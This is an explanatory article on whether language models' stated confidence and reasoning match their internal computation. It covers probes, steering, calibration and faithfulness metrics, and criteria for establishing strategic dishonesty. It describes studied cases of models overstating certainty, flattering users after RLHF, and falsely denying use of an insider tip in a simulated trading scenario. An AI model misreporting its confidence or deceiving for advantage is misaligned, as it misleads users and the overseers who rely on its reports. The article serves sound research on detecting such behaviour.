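# Do language models say what they compute? Stated confidence, written reasoning and the question of dishonesty

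## What would count as a gap, and what would count as dishonesty?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in how to answer people. Between input and output, the program handles only numbers, which researchers can record, search for patterns and change while the program runs. Researchers can therefore study an answer by reading its words or by examining the computation behind it, and the two may not match. A model may write that it is certain when researchers can predict from its internal numbers, better than chance, that the answer is wrong. It may also give a reason that had no part in producing the answer.

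Some researchers have likened this disagreement to lying. Whether the comparison holds depends on what researchers can learn from the internal numbers, and on what else could make a model sound more confident than its accuracy justifies.

### From text to numbers and back

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain it with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "in" takes in information from "New" and "Orleans". Then a small neural network, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms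 each list separately.

An *activation* is the list that a model holds at one layer and one position in the text. Each layer adds its result to the running list instead of replacing it, and researchers call that running list the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the activation h after layer ℓ is, leaving out some rescaling steps,

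hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

The last activation is thus the token's starting list plus everything that the layers have written to it since.

The model converts the final activation at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and starts again. Information in a middle layer affects the words only if later layers carry it to that final activation, and the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

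During pretraining, a language model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and a procedure adjusts its parameters after each prediction to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. A second model usually learns to predict the ratings and replaces the human raters. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear". For example, a rater who cannot check a medical fact can still prefer the answer that sounds confident.

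### What probes, steering and ablation can show

Researchers usually use a *linear probe* to test whether a model's activations carry information about the correctness of its answers. They record activations from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. If the probe also predicts well on new answers, the activations contain something that correlates with correctness.

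A probe trained to detect truth may instead detect something that merely correlates with it. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a truth probe that other researchers had trained. It had scored above 80% on common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which shows that it had not learned to detect truth in general, even though its training had included some other negations.

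Barez and colleagues also warn that the later layers may never use what the probe finds. A complicated probe can learn to predict a property even from noise, so they recommend simple probes and a control in which the same probe is trained on random labels. Subtracting its accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on real ones shows how much of its success is due to the activations. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the activations may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

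To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to an activation:

new h = h + αv

Here v is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, say hesitant and confident ones, and α sets how much of v is added. If adding the "hesitant" direction reliably lowers the model's stated confidence, that direction influences stated confidence. *Ablation* removes a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights. If the model then gets worse at a task, the removed information was probably helping.

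Ablation and steering both have limitations. A model may hold the same information in several places, so ablating it in one place may have no effect even if the model uses it. Ablation can also leave some of the target information in place or remove unrelated information with it. Steering can change several properties at once, and a direction that works on one set of tasks may fail on another. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

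### Measuring confidence

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model replies that they are and that it is 95% sure. The answer is wrong, and the model is right on 40% of questions of this kind.

The 95% is the model's *stated confidence*. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of *calibration*: among the predictions a system makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer.

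A model that gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and gets 70 of them right is calibrated. If it gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and only 40 are right, it is overconfident by 55 percentage points.

A common summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main measure. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

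ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The differences between its stated confidence and its accuracy are 0.55 and 0. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0 = 0.275.

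ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. It can also be zero when a model's stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as it would be if the model got 40% of medical questions right and stated 40% confidence in every answer.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, closes the loophole. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

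If a model always states 95% confidence and is right 40% of the time, its expected Brier score is 0.4 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.5425. If it always states 40% confidence with the same accuracy, its expected score is 0.4 × (0.40 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.40 − 0)² = 0.24.

Now suppose the model gives half its answers 70% confidence and the other half 10%, with accuracies to match. Its overall accuracy is still 40% and its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score drops to 0.15 because its confidence now separates better answers from worse ones. AUROC measures only this separation, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

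These measures compare confidence with accuracy. Finding a gap between words and computation requires comparing stated confidence with *intrinsic confidence*, which researchers estimate from the model's token probabilities or from repeated sampling. Suppose we ask the model the medical question twenty times. If it answers "safe" nineteen times, the statement "95% sure" matches how often the model gives that answer, so the confidence is *faithful* even though it is badly calibrated. If it answers "safe" only eight times, the statement does not match the model's own uncertainty, whether or not "safe" is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated numbers, or the reverse. They found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent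 model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The same distinction applies to *written reasoning*, the text a model produces before its answer. This reasoning is faithful if it describes the factors that produced the answer. An argument that looks sound can be unfaithful as easily as a bad one.

### Five explanations for one wrong answer

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The claim could come from ignorance, from training that rewarded agreement with the user, or from an objective that the user's false belief would help achieve. The output is the same in all three cases. The confident answer about the two medicines has at least five possible explanations.

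The model may hold no information against its answer, perhaps because its training text repeated a common error. Repeated samples would then agree, rephrasing the question would not change the answer, and a probe for correctness would do no better than chance at any layer. This does happen. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that false answers built on real associations involve much the same recall as true ones. On such answers, detectors that work from internal states reached an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 in LLaMA models. But a model that lacks the fact about these two medicines may still carry a signal that its answers about drug interactions are often wrong. That signal would be enough to make "95% sure" the wrong thing to write.

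Another possibility is a *readout failure*, where the model has the information but it does not reach the output. A probe would then assign the answer, say, 40% while the model writes 95%, and patching or steering the relevant activation at a later layer should improve the answer. Asking for the same facts separately can also reveal the problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave a model questions with a correct candidate and a distractor, and also asked it directly about the two facts that decide between them. In one configuration of Claude, 60.66% of the wrong choices came on questions where the model had answered both direct questions correctly. Both facts were missing in at most 5.5% of the errors. The experiment did not use activations, so it shows only that the failure occurs somewhere between having a fact and applying it.

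A third possibility is that the model cannot observe its own state. Its uncertainty may well shape which answer it gives, but the computation that writes "I am 95% sure" has no access to that uncertainty and produces a number that would look natural in the sentence. This is *confabulation*, a plausible account given without access to the facts it describes and without intent to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a demonstration in which a model is asked to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Every step is deterministic until the final question, which asks for the number, and only the reply to that question is sampled randomly. Different runs can then report different numbers, although the model's state was identical in all of them until the last reply, so the report cannot describe a choice made earlier in that run. For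 the medical answer, the test is to change the internal uncertainty by steering and see whether the stated number changes with it. Another useful check is to give the question and answer to a second model. If the second model predicts the first one's success rate as well as the first one's own report does, that report gives no sign of self-observation.

Training may have taught the model a confident style. In that case, its stated confidence should stay near 95% on both easy and hard questions, and the pretrained version should show less of this habit than the post-trained version. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration, even where accuracy improves. A trained style can coexist with a readout failure and may cause one. If late layers have learned to produce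 "95%" in every medical answer, information from earlier layers won't affect the number.

The remaining explanation is that the model represents the answer as doubtful but writes "95% sure" because of what the statement will achieve, such as stopping the user's questions or getting a good rating. A probe alone cannot distinguish this from a readout failure, since the model represents doubt and writes a confident sentence in both cases. Changing what the model would gain by sounding confident can help tell them apart. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that stated confidence did not drop when the penalty for wrong answers rose, which looks more like habit than calculation.

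### Four conditions for strategic dishonesty

*Strategic dishonesty* means stating what the model represents as false, or hiding what it represents as true, because of the effect this will have. To establish it, a study would have to show four things:

1. The activations contain a representation that contradicts the output.
2. The model uses that representation.
3. The output departs from it.
4. The departure changes with the incentive to mislead.

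The contrary representation has to exist in the same context as the suspect output. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make it drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They suspect that the first prompt changed what the model represents as true, so that its false statement about its identity was in a sense sincere. A truth probe trained only on honest answers has a related weakness. In its training data, the correct answer and the model's coming output are always the same, so the probe may have learned either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples are available.

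The natural way to test for use is to intervene on the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the newspaper, it was relying on that representation. The medical model would pass a similar test if it picked this answer when asked which of its answers a pharmacist should check, and stopped picking it after researchers ablated the doubt signal.

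A single output is not enough to establish a departure. Shkolnikov describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce insider trading and another to decide whether to say it will confess or cover it up. A quarter of the time, the program announces both a crime and a cover-up, though it has no tendency towards either. A language model also picks its words partly by chance, so it could output "95%" even if it gave "40%" a higher probability. The probabilities before a word is picked, or many repeated samples, show which words the model is most likely to produce.

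The incentive condition does the most to distinguish dishonesty from more ordinary explanations, such as unreliability. Shkolnikov's example is a simulated trader that keeps its gains only if it denies having used a tip. A model that tends to make false denials after using the tip, but not false confessions when it hasn't used it, is responding to the advantage of the falsehood, whereas a model that errs in both directions is just unreliable. Even a response to advantage can be a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog has learned that whining gets the door opened, but it may have no idea what its owner believes. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, reflex is the better explanation. For the medical model, a researcher would vary whether the user can check the answer, whether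 the user already distrusts it, and whether anything depends on being believed. The researcher would also need to measure the model's intrinsic confidence each time, because a prompt that mentions high stakes may change the model's actual uncertainty as well as its wording.

The conditions don't specify where the motive came from, which may have been a prompt or training data. Shkolnikov treats that as a separate question and warns against mistaking an objective that a researcher assigned to a role for one that the model developed by itself.

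### Can the word "lying" apply at all?

Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something the speaker does not believe, and deception as intentionally causing a false belief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that many falsehoods meet neither definition, such as jokes, fiction, role play and plain mistakes. On this view, a pattern that a probe can decode falls well short of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would call a representation belief-like only to the degree that it is accurate where the model ought to be accurate, coherent across negations and rephrasings, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. They allow that language models may contain no such representations.

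*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a chat assistant as a system that plays a character, so we can discuss its apparent deception without using the word in its literal human sense, just as we don't accuse an actor of deception for speaking a villain's lies. Smith and colleagues think that many test scenarios prompt this kind of role-play. When they gave Gemini the part of a guard hiding a security breach from the President, its reply included stage directions about posture and tone of voice, which suggests that it was writing a scene.

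The four conditions are functional. They concern what a representation does, what the output is, and what makes the output change, so a researcher can check each one without deciding whether a program has beliefs or intentions. Shi and colleagues also ask for functional evidence that a model has an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it selects outputs on that basis. *AI Deception* (2025) uses a weaker standard. It counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour, so a trained confident style might qualify if it earned the model better ratings. The four conditions exclude that style unless the confidence also changes with the incentive.

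This answers the worry about belief better than the worry about characters. If a model lies only within a story, its false statements should depend on the instruction to play the part, not on what it would gain from misleading the actual user. That can be tested, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests the related question of whether a persona's statements differ from what the model internally treats as true. But a model could play a deceptive character while answering real patients, meet all four conditions, and do the same harm as any other liar, and whether we then blamed the character or the system would be a matter of wording.

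### The 2023 taxonomy

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to sort these cases. Earlier studies had found that probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers had concluded that models "lie". Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were small models even then, on three sets of factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to an answer with the output of a linear probe on the model's last layer. On one set, CREAK, the probe was 71.0% accurate, compared with 50.4% for GPT-J's own answers. On another, BoolQ, the difference was less than one point.

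They then divided the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model's answer were. They used "model confabulation" more narrowly than usual, for cases where the answer was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. "Heterogeneity" covered cases where the probe and the answer each did better on different questions. They reserved "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the answer was confidently wrong and the probe was confidently right. In most disagreements, one of the two was uncertain. The "deception" cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

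Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. This is not very surprising, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples and the model had answered without any. Averaging the model's and the probe's predictions also beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-J scored 84.1%, its probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. If the model had been hiding what the probe detected, its answers should have added little to the probe's accuracy.

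The proportions are weak evidence about current models, and Liu and colleagues expected better prompts to change them. They also described meeting the criteria for their "deception" category as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. The category covers cases where a signal in the model contradicts its output. It does not test whether the model used that signal, or whether it would have answered differently if it had nothing to gain.

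## Does the confidence a model states match its own uncertainty?

Liu, Casper and colleagues compared a model's answers with the output of a probe trained on its activations. Most studies of stated confidence instead compare how certain the model's wording sounds with how likely the model was to give that answer. The two usually match poorly. Chat models word almost everything as certain unless the prompt asks them to express uncertainty, and even then their hedges match their own uncertainty only loosely.

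### Measuring the answer and its wording

The cheapest measure of intrinsic confidence uses the probabilities that the model gives to its own tokens. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters. For longer answers, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages over all T tokens in the answer:

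confidence = (1/T) × Σ p(token t, given everything before it)

This measure needs no extra runs of the model, but it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model that always gives 1961 as Barack Obama's year of birth may split its probability between "1961" and "August 4, 1961", which lowers the average.

Repeated sampling gets around this by comparing meanings. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, had models answer each question twenty more times. A second language model then judged which of the new answers contradicted the original assertion A:

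confidence in A = 1 − (answers that contradict A ÷ 20)

If the original answer is "1961", "I think he was born in 1961" counts as agreement and "Probably 1955" as a contradiction. On 100 examples, these scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels.

Yona and colleagues score the wording by its *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give to an assertion judging only by how the model phrased it. A judge model assigns the score after seeing examples, some based on surveys of how people understand phrases such as "almost certain". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge prompt in which "The answer is 100" rates 1.0 and a claim that someone was "probably born" in a certain town rates 0.689. That judge's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings on short answers, but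 only 0.63 on longer texts.

### The faithfulness formula

For a response with N assertions, faithfulness is

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model makes three assertions about a medicine with intrinsic confidence of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, but its wording conveys a confidence of 0.95 in each. The differences between stated and intrinsic confidence are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.65, which average 0.383, so F is about 0.62. If the model had stated the first assertion firmly, called the second a toss-up and said the third was unlikely, F would be close to 1, whether or not any of the assertions was true.

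Averaging F over a whole dataset favours models that are seldom unsure. If a model never hedges, its stated confidence is always 1.0, and its F on each answer equals its intrinsic confidence. If that intrinsic confidence averages 0.9, the model scores 0.9.

Yona and colleagues correct for this with *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average F within each bin, and weight the bins equally. The model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.95 in the highest and 0.5 overall. They therefore treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

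That baseline is right for a model that always sounds certain, but a model can score higher by using another fixed level of confidence, which is just as uninformative. Wording every answer at 0.8, roughly "probably", would score 0.66, and wording every answer at 0.5 would score 0.75, because no confidence level is more than 0.5 away. A score in this range is therefore evidence of faithful wording only if the model's decisiveness also rises and falls with its confidence.

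### Scores of 0.5 to 0.7

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts the typical cMFG of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. In the 2024 experiments, five GPT and Gemini models answered two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, they scored 0.52 to 0.57 and never hedged, even on answers they often contradicted when asked again. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on one set, but adding worked examples to that instruction lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4's best score was 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, because the models hedged some answers they were sure of and stated some doubtful ones without hedging.

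In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. They also changed the judge's instructions, because in their check the 2024 version's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own. But the main finding from 2024 was that models didn't hedge at all, so it doesn't depend on a precise judge.

When not asked to express uncertainty, the 16 models had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of four simple requests for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Across datasets and prompts, average decisiveness had a statistically significant correlation with average confidence in only two models. Longer prompts, which told a model that it had good insight into its own uncertainty, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Some of that gain could come from models hedging everything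 a little more, which also raises cMFG.

### Numerical ratings near the top of the scale

When researchers ask a model to state its confidence as a number, they don't need a judge. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) compared 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Sixteen were base models, which have had only pretraining, and 14 were instruction-tuned. The models did eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar or answering multiple-choice questions, and two tasks with free-form answers. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On the classification tasks, the researchers compared this rating with the probability of the chosen option, calculated from the model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities.

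The models' stated confidence barely tracked their own uncertainty from one question to the next. The average correlation was 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The choice of prompts probably raised this figure, because Zhang and colleagues tried various example ratings on three models and kept ones that gave a good balance of correlation and accuracy.

This is partly because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Smaller base models mostly gave an 8 or a 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a fairly safe answer from a guess. The probabilities in instruction-tuned models cluster too, averaging about 0.88, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 in base models.

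Averaging can make the relation look stronger than it is. When Zhang and colleagues averaged ratings and probabilities over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. Much of this came from instruction-tuned models having higher values on both measures. Among the instruction-tuned models, the correlation between the averages was −0.005.

However, the question-by-question correlation between stated confidence and the model's uncertainty was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On the trivia questions, the researchers measured uncertainty with semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. In nine of ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, the ratings followed this measure more closely after instruction tuning. But they matched the model's actual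 accuracy less well, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in base models. This is in line with other evidence that post-training makes models sound surer than they should.

A model's stated confidence carries some information about whether its answer is right. In a small test, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. A majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%.

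Zhang and colleagues also added remarks before the questions they asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The remarks were praise for the model ("You are a genius"), claims that its earlier answers were totally wrong, or nonsense about talking to a toaster.

| Added text | Average rating (0–10) | Correlation with logit-based confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
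| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to report its own probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark raised the confidence ratings and weakened their relation to the model's probabilities. Directly asking for an honest reading made no significant difference. The ratings rose even after a remark about a toaster, which gives a model no obvious reason to overstate its confidence, so the effect looks more like sensitivity to the surrounding text than strategy.

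### Calibrated and still unfaithful

A model that says "60% sure" after every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if its intrinsic confidence is 0.9 on half of the answers and 0.3 on the other half, every statement is 0.3 away from the model's own uncertainty. In the reverse case, which Yona, Geva and Matias call an "honest mistake", the model gives the same wrong answer every time and states it with certainty.

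In practice, too, faithful wording does not reliably accompany good calibration. In the *MetaFaith* experiments, Liu and colleagues compared each model's cMFG with the ECE and Brier score of its intrinsic confidence. Of the 32 correlations, half were weaker than 0.25, and all but one of the stronger ones were positive. Higher ECE and Brier scores are worse, so in these cases wording tended to be more faithful where intrinsic confidence was a worse guide to accuracy. A method for improving calibration can also make wording less faithful. Fact-and-Reflection, which has a model set out facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, cut GPT-4o mini's cMFG on one dataset from 0.57 to 0.21.

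Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithful confidence is the more attainable goal. Existing confidence signals usually separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In their simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, refusing doubtful questions to cut errors to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers. Faithful hedging would keep those answers. A model can hedge faithfully without determining what is true, because it only has to detect its own confidence, say 0.6, and choose words to match.

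We can measure how often a model contradicts itself over twenty runs, but the computation behind a single answer may not contain that information in a form that can affect the wording. Yona and colleagues also warn that training could teach a model a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Its stated confidence would then appear to match its uncertainty without depending on its internal state.

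### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, and readers may take the working as a sign of careful thought. Gani and colleagues tested seven models on five datasets of mathematics, science, law and other difficult questions. They split the working into steps, had a judge score the decisiveness of each step, and estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways:

- *Sampling consistency* restarts the model just before a step, generates ten continuations and counts how many are consistent with the original step.
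- *DeepConf* measures how strongly the token probabilities favour a few candidates.
- *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (RCC) uses activations to link the tokens of successive steps, and carries doubt from earlier steps forward.

The two models Gani and colleagues studied most closely, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, had average scores between 0.66 and 0.78. These are higher than the scores of ordinary chat models but not directly comparable, because they use a revised metric, cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model actually shows. The 0.5 baseline doesn't apply to this metric, since a model whose confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1.0 can score 0.8 by sounding certain all the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B got 6.3% of the answers right with an average decisiveness of 0.68.

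The three estimates gave different results for the same text. Across steps, decisiveness correlated at 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with sampling consistency. A researcher would conclude that wording follows confidence fairly well if they used only DeepConf, but barely at all if they used only sampling.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained further on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its RCC confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Its cMFG\* under RCC dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5 7B changed in the same direction. The retrained models wrote more hesitation and self-correction but were no less confident by this measure, so their wording expressed too much doubt. But hesitation over a step isn't necessarily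 doubt about the final answer, since the model may simply have learned to check its work that way.

Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful left the reasoning models' scores almost unchanged.

### Does "probably" have a stable meaning within one model?

The decisiveness score assumes that a model uses hedges as people do. A model could instead use each hedge consistently in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9, a user could learn to read the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for such consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence, estimated by repeated sampling, over all sentences containing it. They then used the average to predict the model's confidence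 in new sentences with the same hedge.

Within a dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For most models, a given hedge, such as "probably", went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but mainly because its confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of average confidence across hedges was only about 8% of the mean. A user could predict the model's confidence from the word "possibly", but the prediction would be almost the same for "very likely".

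For most models, the order of the hedges was similar from one dataset to the next, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9, but much of this consistency came from the distinction between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed the same for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. *MetaFaith*'s prompting method made the hedges even harder to tell apart in all four models that Liu and Cohan tested with it.

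GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most recent leading models in any of these studies, and newer models have since surpassed them. Studies of closed models found that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and later GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, express flat certainty by default, and that the meaning of hedges is unstable in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generations. The evidence for the weak correlation between stated confidence and logits, the effect of praise and criticism, and the harm from reasoning training comes from open models, most with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, was tested only in a side comparison.

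### Is sampling agreement what the model "thinks"?

All these studies compare a model's words with a proxy for its uncertainty, and the proxies have faults. Agreement among samples depends on how the researcher draws them. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes the same model contradict itself more often. Liu, Yona and colleagues generated their comparison answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so an unlikely answer can count as much as a likely one. Token probabilities can be badly calibrated, and Zhang and colleagues decline to treat them as the model's true uncertainty.

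When a model's stated confidence disagrees with a proxy for its uncertainty, the stated confidence may be the better guide. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the stated confidence of RLHF models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, although it is still too high. Studies of activations also suggest that no single output captures everything a model represents about its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations in Gemma 3 27B just before the answer and a separate, calibrated confidence score each carried information about stated confidence that the other lacked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained.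 A mismatch between stated confidence and one proxy is therefore weak evidence that a model represents one level of confidence and states another.

The objection is weaker against the finding that models sound certain by default, because wording that never changes cannot track any measure of uncertainty that does. Liu, Yona and colleagues also tried other measures in early experiments and dropped them because they matched the wording poorly, so their choice probably made the models look better.

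Agreement among samples also matters in its own right. Yona, Geva and Matias propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. If someone reads that two medicines are safe together, but the model gave a different answer in twelve of twenty other runs, that person has good reason to want to know, whatever the model's internal confidence.

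## How does a model produce the confidence it states?

If a user asks a model how sure it is of a trivia answer and it writes "highly likely", those words could come from an evaluation of that particular answer, from a general habit of sounding certain, or from both. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a lossy channel. To find where the loss occurs, researchers have to trace the model's computation, because comparing outputs can't show it.

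In 2026 several groups found that a model can evaluate its answer before anyone asks it to rate its confidence, and that this evaluation influences the rating. But the evaluation seems to reflect how firmly the model will stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

### A rating prepared before the request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two hypotheses. A model might compute its confidence only when prompted for it, from the earlier question and answer. Or it might compute its confidence while processing the answer, store the result, and retrieve it later.

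Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered trivia questions. In a second run, the prompt repeated the question and Gemma's answer, started a new line, and asked for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so the next token began the rating. Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right. Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

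The line break just after the answer mattered most. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the activation at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the later request for a rating. If changing this activation changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant there before the request.

The team first tried steering, using the average activation for 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings minus the average for 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding this direction at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, where Gemma produces the rating, worked best in later layers, from 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

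The second test was *patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The team hid the answer from Gemma by replacing the starting lists of numbers for the answer's tokens with averages, and the confidence ratings dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the activation at the neighbouring token recovered none.

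To rule out that the line break only held a copy of the answer, which Gemma then evaluated at the end, the team swapped line-break activations between different questions. When a highly rated answer received the activation from a poorly rated one, its rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between similarly rated answers, which measured the disruption any foreign activation causes. A copied answer to an unrelated question would not have shifted the ratings so consistently in these directions.

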